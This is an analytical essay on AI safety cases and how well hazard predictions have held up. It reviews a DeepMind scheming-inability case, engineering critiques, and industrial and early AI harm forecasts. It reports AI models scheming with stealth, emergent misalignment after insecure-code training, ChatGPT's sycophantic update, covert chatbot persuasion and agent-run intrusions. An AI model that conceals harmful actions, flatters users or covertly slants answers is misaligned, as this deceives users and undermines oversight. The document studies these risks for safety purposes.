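The reviewers challenge the first step most directly with two accidents. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and the ordinary controls failed, but nobody at either company was hiding anything.

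Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's met it. That one example refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It also refutes the first step as written, because a misaligned model could make the same sort of mistake as a careful employee. The broad claim that the model could not cause severe harm therefore fails.

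The narrower claim, that a model needs stealth to cause severe harm *by scheming*, still holds in a weaker form: deliberate harm usually requires some concealment. An accident shows that controls sometimes fail, but not that someone who wants them to fail can rely on that. A model that made harmful changes without hiding them would probably be caught several times before one got through, and its developer could then stop using it. But the CrowdStrike accident casts doubt on how much concealment is needed, since a single change that looks ordinary may be enough.

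The reviewers also mention Société Générale, which is a better test because the harm involved deliberate concealment. A trader at the French bank hid unauthorized bets that cost it about €4.9 billion in 2008. This supports the idea that such harm requires stealth, but the reviewers did not regard it as a case of top human-level stealth. The first step would be more defensible if it set the bar at the level of concealment that has defeated ordinary controls. Gemini 2.5 Pro might still have been below that bar, but tests comparing it with the most skilled humans could not establish this.

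The premise also leaves out harm that involves no scheming. The reviewers describe how a company might rely on AI so heavily that its staff no longer understand their own systems. They suggest either narrowing the top-level claim or adding arguments for the other routes to harm. They also recommend showing that the model lacks both abilities, so that the case still holds if one turns out to be unnecessary.

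### The critique from York

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers at the University of York, argue more generally that AI safety researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the engineering behind it. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because the test planes did not crash. They object that many AI safety cases rely mainly on the absence of failures in testing.

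In their approach, the developer identifies hazards at the start, removes those it can, reduces the risk from the rest, and records what risk remains and who has accepted it. For intrusions by novices, a developer might leave some hacking material out of the training data, train the model to refuse requests, and then monitor accounts. The safety case would explain what each measure achieved and why the remaining risk was tolerable. Feakins and colleagues also fault the cyber template for attaching evidence about monitoring directly to its claim about new attacks. Having a monitoring team does not show that the team will be fast enough, so the developer also needs to argue that it will be.

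This is good advice, and some of it helps with hazards that nobody has listed. An agent that can reach only the systems it needs for its work will do less damage when something unexpected goes wrong, whatever the cause, while a test for one particular danger offers no such protection.

But the York approach does not supply the completeness premise either. Feakins and colleagues illustrate the approach with the claim that a frontier AI system will not lead to catastrophe. They support this claim by examining two hazardous events: a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals, and a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They present these as two examples among many and say it is currently unclear which events a developer should identify, so controlling both would not prove the claim.

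Traditional safety cases have failed in this way too. Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise. They cite the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the plane.

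*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025) proposes a wider approach, which considers the whole system in which people use a model, weighs safety alongside concerns such as privacy and equity, and builds on established safety practice. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The approach suits a particular product, such as an agent that answers customers' questions for a bank, because somebody can describe the bank, its staff and its customers. The developer of the underlying model, however, would have to describe every setting in which other firms might use it.

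The best defense of inability arguments is that they require less of the developer. Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument because it was the simplest and best understood kind available, and because developers were already relying on the same reasoning without writing it down. If a model cannot do something dangerous, the developer does not need to know who its users are or whether its safeguards work. This is a large advantage for a general-purpose model, but it disappears once the model acquires the ability. A developer that has spent years testing for inability may then have few of the design records that the York approach requires.

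### Safety cases or risk reports?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that developers should write safety cases at all. His 2025 post on the subject is titled *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. Feakins and colleagues report his view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* describes a similar worry, that people asked to argue that a system is safe may reason toward that conclusion instead of assessing the risk. But it also notes that writing a safety case makes researchers state their assumptions and consider rare failures that ordinary testing might miss.

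Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case brings together evidence about risk throughout development, so the objection applies mainly to cases written at the end. But a team can collect evidence for years while hoping for a particular answer. The DeepMind case offers some support to both sides. One of its essential premises rests on a short comparison with human employees, as one might expect when people are arguing for a conclusion. But because the premise was written down, outsiders could find it and attack it.

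A risk report has a clear advantage when the list of hazards is incomplete, because its author can estimate u at 2%, explain why, and leave readers to decide whether that is acceptable. The author of a safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough, and may be tempted to leave u out. But a safety case can include the same estimate, and a risk report that covers only known hazards is as incomplete as a safety case that omits u.

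Anthropic has published risk reports about sabotage by its own models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed them. METR's reviews covered a pilot report from the summer of 2025 and, in March 2026, a report on Claude Opus 4.6. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls this the closest work to its own, but says its reviewers had only limited engagement with DeepMind. Closer contact lets reviewers ask questions and see confidential evidence, though they may also start to share the developer's assumptions.

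To avoid this, the reviewers of the Google DeepMind case recommend that outsiders map the routes to harm themselves before reading the developer's version. This would also provide the second list needed to estimate how many hazards are missing. Time is a harder problem, because the case was meant to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for four months, and a three-month review like theirs would use up most of that period.

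## How well earlier hazard predictions have held up

A second list of hazards is only useful if the people who write such lists are reasonably good at predicting hazards. Engineers have tested this since the 1980s by having separate teams analyze the same system, or by comparing an analysis with real accidents. AI researchers have a shorter record, but some of their predictions from 2019 to 2022 are now old enough to check. In both fields, people have been fairly good at naming the kind of harm and much worse at predicting how it would happen, how often, and when.

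### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams analyzed the risks of the same ammonia store in a project called ASSURANCE. The site had a refrigerated tank that could hold 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurized tanks, a pipeline, and places for ships and trucks to unload. The teams received the same documents and the same answers to their questions, but each used its own methods. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared their results.

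All seven teams found the most important hazardous events, although their scenarios differed substantially in detail. They also assessed a common set of accidents so that they would be estimating the same things. Six teams gave numerical frequencies, and some of their estimates were very far apart.

| What the teams estimated | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How often the connection between a truck and its unloading arm fails | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 480 years |
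| How often one of the pressurized tanks ruptures | Once in 2.5 million years | Once in 77,000 years |
| How far a set concentration of gas spreads after a ship's tank ruptures | 65 meters | 10 kilometers |
| How many people an accident affects, at a frequency of once in 100,000 years | 20 | 2,000 |

The last row depends on an invented population, which the project made unusually dense to bring out differences between the teams. Without the most pessimistic team, the range is 20 to 200 people.

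Many of the differences came from decisions about what to count. For a leak from the main pipeline, one team considered 10 meters of pipe and another 1,000. Some teams included valves and others did not, and teams sometimes chose different figures from the same source of failure data. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty. Two assessors who agree that "the pipeline may leak" may therefore be estimating the probability of quite different events.

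The six teams that used numbers agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. They nearly agreed on which were most likely, and all six put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. The seventh team put that accident among the most likely. It had counted how many independent things would have to go wrong, without considering how likely each was.

A developer can probably trust a ranking of harm classes more than the probabilities attached to them. But the exercise measured whether teams agreed, and teams that agree can all be wrong. Observation can't settle whether an accident happens once in 480 years or once in 6.7 million, because both intervals are too long to wait out.

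### How much an analysis misses

Comparing an analysis with real accidents is a better test. Suokas did this for HAZOP in a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, and also had people analyze the same object separately. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports the results. Analysts using HAZOP found 89% of the hazards it was designed to look for, and 71% of those in accident reports. Separate analysts fully agreed on the hazards in only one of three studies. When Suokas also counted the deviations and underlying conditions that could lead to an accident, agreement fell to as low as 50%.

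Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a databank. For each incident, they judged which contributing factors an analysis of the whole plant would have identified. They considered four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA.

| Where the contributing factor lay | Share that the methods would have identified |
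|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All factors | 55% |

The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of what the plant was doing. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover management problems mostly in general terms. For example, an analysis might list poor communication as a hazard without specifying which message would fail to reach whom.

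These figures may be too generous. Nobody had carried out the analyses before the incidents, so the evaluators had to imagine what an analyst would have found. They already knew what had gone wrong, which makes the causes look easier to find.

Caseley and colleagues had a more natural experiment, in which two contractors competing to supply the UK's Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle each wrote their own list of hazards for the same requirement. Independent auditors compared the lists halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end.

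| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| First contractor's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Second contractor's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found in total | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total, including hazards neither found | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The last row estimates how many hazards both contractors had missed, based on the overlap between their lists. The estimate is 11 or 12 halfway through and about one by the end. The hazards that only one contractor listed were ordinary. One had left out excessive vibration, and the other inadequate ventilation.

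The improvement is encouraging, but part of it may come from how the hazards were matched. A different auditor did the second comparison, and matching sometimes required judgment. For example, one contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. An auditor could count that as one match, three matches or none. Both contractors had also used HAZOP and checklists, so they may have overlooked some of the same hazards.

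The contractors often disagreed about the severity of hazards they had both identified. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but for two of the others, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other chose "catastrophic". Some of the differences reflected the designs themselves, since one used more toxic materials, but an assessor who had seen only one list would not have known that a rating was in doubt.

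### Two methods on one system

Which hazards an analysis misses depends partly on the method. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes automatically. They compared the results with an earlier STPA analysis of the same system. Both methods found 13 of the hazards, STPA alone found nine, and FMEA alone found eight.

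A team that used only one method would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 known hazards. Based on the overlap between the two methods' findings, the estimated total is about 35, so perhaps five more remained. This estimate is rough because the same researchers were involved in both analyses and the second was not blind to the first. STPA described causes in more detail, especially failures of communication between components, but the overall results were similar.

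Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes a comparison that went much better for STPA. An experienced team did a HAZOP of part of a fertilizer plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP had missed one of the contributing causes, that a gas supply valve needed to close when another part of the plant shut down. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire then analyzed the same design, using only information available before the plant opened. With less than half the people and less than half the time, it anticipated the causes of the fire.

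The second team didn't know about the fire, which strengthens the comparison. But the comparison used a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so only STPA could win on that incident. A fairer test would include accidents that HAZOP had predicted, to see whether STPA would miss any. Leveson, who developed the theory behind STPA, acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

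Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. The trials give that view some support, but the ammonia teams' frequency estimates differed so much that estimating probabilities seems at least as weak.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) assessed the risk of accidents at American commercial nuclear power plants. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to an NRC history, the study predicted that small coolant leaks and operator errors could contribute significantly to a meltdown.

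Four years later, on March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed when the pressure rose, but then failed to close, and coolant escaped. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal, and no instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. The President's Commission found that poor training had left the operators unprepared, and that their actions turned what should have been a minor incident into the loss of the reactor.

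The study was right about the kind of accident, a small leak that operators made worse. Neither of the two plants it had examined in detail had the same make of reactor as Three Mile Island, so this part of its analysis evidently applied beyond the designs it was based on. It did not predict which plant would have the accident, or when.

The correct prediction didn't prevent the accident. The President's Commission suggested that the control room's designers had perhaps concentrated on large breaks, which leave operators little time to act, and had ignored what operators would need during a slow leak. Even without knowing which valve would stick, a reader who took the warning about small leaks seriously could have asked for better training and an instrument that showed when water was boiling.

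The accident is much weaker evidence about the study's probabilities. At the study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years is about 2.5%, so the accident counts somewhat against the estimate but can't refute it. Reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis had already praised the study's methods, but they called some of its calculations "indefensible" and criticized its summary for ignoring uncertainty. The NRC accepted the reviewers' findings and told its staff to use such techniques with caution.

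The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts how the Three Mile Island accident restored the study's credibility. The accident supported the study's account of how reactors fail, which reviewers had largely praised, but it did not support the numbers they had criticized.

### AI harms that people named early

AI researchers also listed possible harms before most people had used a language model. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of text in a similar style. It held back the largest version because it worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. In December 2021, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which described 21 risks in six areas. Other researchers wrote about particular technologies.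 Five of the harms these researchers named have since become common enough, or well enough studied, to compare with the predictions.

**Encouraging self-harm.** As an example of false or harmful information, Weidinger and colleagues cited a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it answered, "I think you should." The later deaths that led to lawsuits followed a different pattern. Megan Garcia's complaint describes months of attachment to a chatbot character rather than a single piece of terrible advice. Weidinger and colleagues had also warned that people might trust humanlike systems too much, but in a different section of the DeepMind list.

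The list did not include estimates of scale. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Most of them may have received helpful answers, but even a low rate of bad answers would affect many people.

**Sexual deepfakes.** In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Chesney and Citron warned that people would use fake videos for sexual exploitation, to disrupt elections and to endanger national security. The same year, Deeptrace, a company that tracked such videos, reported that 96% of the nearly 15,000 it had found online were pornographic. The warning about sexual exploitation was therefore mostly an observation that an existing harm would continue.

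Making fake nude images of real people became much easier. Early makers often needed many pictures of a victim and some technical skill, though an app that could produce a fake nude from a single photograph of a woman appeared briefly in 2019. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "undressing" websites that had received 200 million visits in six months. By January 2026, users were making such images with Grok, a mainstream chatbot, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. An assessor in 2019 who considered only skilled people targeting famous women would have missed the risk that schoolchildren could make these images on their phones.

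In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) considered whether OpenAI's code-writing model, Codex, would help criminals. They concluded that it did not yet make malware materially easier to develop, but expected that stronger models would. They were right to limit this conclusion to the models of the time.

The 2021 analysis dealt mainly with a tool that helps a person write code. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used an AI agent for 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 organizations. That group was not a novice, but another attacker, who breached 14 companies, was low-skilled. The claim about novices therefore also came true, though it took about five years and a kind of system that the 2021 analysis had barely covered.

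**False legal information.** Weidinger and colleagues worried that someone might unintentionally break the law by following a model's bad legal advice. The best-known cases instead involve lawyers who gave false information to judges. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025, researchers had collected hundreds of similar cases.

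Disinformation was the main worry about GPT-2. People did use later models to produce propaganda, but it was hard to get anyone to read it. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert influence operations that had used its models and said that none appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. The models made propaganda cheaper to write, but distributing it and gaining readers' trust were still difficult.

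| Harm class | What the early warnings got right | What they got wrong or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm | Chatbots might encourage suicide, and people might trust them too much | The combination of the two over months, and the scale |
| Sexual deepfakes | The main victims and the type of injury | How easy it would become, and how young some perpetrators would be |
| Intrusions | Stronger coding models would help attackers | Agents that do most of the work, and when they would arrive |
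| False legal information | Invented information would cause legal harm | Lawyers would be among those deceived |
| Disinformation | Propagandists would use the models | How little cheaper text would increase their audience |

The most useful warnings were moderately abstract. The detailed examples were often wrong about who would be involved. A developer that had prepared only for those examples would have tested whether its chatbot gave a suicidal person a single bad answer, but not how it behaved in the third month of a conversation.

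### Persuasion in the open and in secret

The DeepMind list also included the risk that conversational systems could exploit users' trust to manipulate them. Two experiments published in 2026 suggest that a broad claim about AI persuasion covers two different routes to persuasion, one strong and one weak.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

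In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

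Evidence from open conversations with AI supports a 2021 prediction that AI would change political opinions, but there is much less evidence that it does so by quietly slanting its everyday answers. This difference affects the choice of safeguards, since a developer can require a campaign's chatbot to identify itself but would need to audit ordinary answers to find a hidden slant.

A hidden slant may still matter because it could reach more people. If the effects added up across people, it would need to reach 21 times as many people as the open conversations to have the same total effect. A popular assistant could do that, because its users do not have to agree to a political discussion. The experiment also covered only one policy, and the chatbot had to wait for users to mention it. A more aggressive chatbot might have moved opinion further, though more users might have noticed.

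### Surprises that no list named

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, and said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not. When they changed the training examples so that the user had asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared. The intention implied by the examples seems to have mattered more than the code.

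Before publishing, the researchers showed other AI researchers a list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. Asking before publication gives better evidence than asking afterward, when many would have remembered suspecting the results all along.

A very general class, such as "a model may behave in ways its developer did not intend", includes this result, but nobody would have known from that description to ask a model about its plans for humanity after training it narrowly on bad code. A developer could have caught the problem only by testing behavior broadly after every round of training, whether or not it had a reason to expect trouble.

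A developer can also be unprepared for a hazard that researchers have already identified. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) measured *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that none of the tests it used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. The company went ahead because the standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked the model.

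Sycophancy had been identified as a problem, just as the Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks, but in both cases the people making the decision were looking at other measurements.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The early lists rarely gave dates. Other forecasters did, and Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of their predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated AI, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

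Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

These were forecasts of ability and money, not of harm. But if a developer plans its safeguards around a forecast that underestimates how fast ability will grow, the safeguards will come too late. Results on the novice-intrusion tests went from reassuring to alarming in only eight months.

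Adding a fixed correction to every future forecast would be a mistake. The predictions Todd scored all concern the same period, and many of them depended on the speed of AI progress. Those predictions failed together when progress was faster than expected, so their misses are not independent evidence that forecasters are too cautious. If progress slows, the next set could be too optimistic.

### Why the record is hard to read

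People who know how something ended find it hard to recall how uncertain it was. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with several possible outcomes. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, and they rated it as more probable than the people he hadn't told, even when he asked them to judge from the account alone.

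The investigators of Three Mile Island may have had the same difficulty. Physics Today quotes their conclusion that, given the deficiencies they had found, such an accident was "eventually inevitable". Perhaps it was, but other plants also had deficiencies and did not lose a reactor. The American Nuclear Society similarly warns that the Reactor Safety Study's success looks inevitable in later histories because the study turned out well. Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the outcome from the people whose foresight they are testing, as the fertilizer researchers did.

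Broad predictions create a different problem, because some can hardly fail. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, which for a single yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives a 99% chance of AI being used for fraud next year will score 0.0001 if it happens, which is almost perfect but is no evidence of good judgment. A fair test compares the forecaster with a simple baseline, such as predicting that next year's losses will equal this year's. The early AI lists contain no probabilities, so nobody can score them this way.

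Some predicted harms don't happen because people acted on the warning. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented misuse, or there may have been little to prevent. In August 2019, two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model and no wave of fake news followed, which favors the second explanation. But few people had heard of the copy, and by then researchers had had six months to study the smaller versions.

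No commercial reactor has had the kind of large pipe break that so worried designers before Three Mile Island. Such breaks may be very rare, or the designers' precautions may have prevented them, and engineers can't easily tell which.

Warnings that did not come true are harder to find than those that did. Suppose researchers published 200 specific warnings about AI in 2020 and ten had come true by 2026. Journalists would quote the ten, and a reader might think the researchers had unusual foresight, although the other 190 had failed or could still come true. Choosing self-harm, deepfakes and intrusions for study because they are in the news creates the same bias. Hazards that companies considered and dismissed are even harder to check, because most companies never publish them.

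The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, records harms and near misses involving AI systems, but it does not list warnings that did not come true. To work out how often a certain kind of warning comes true, someone would have to collect the warnings before knowing their outcomes.
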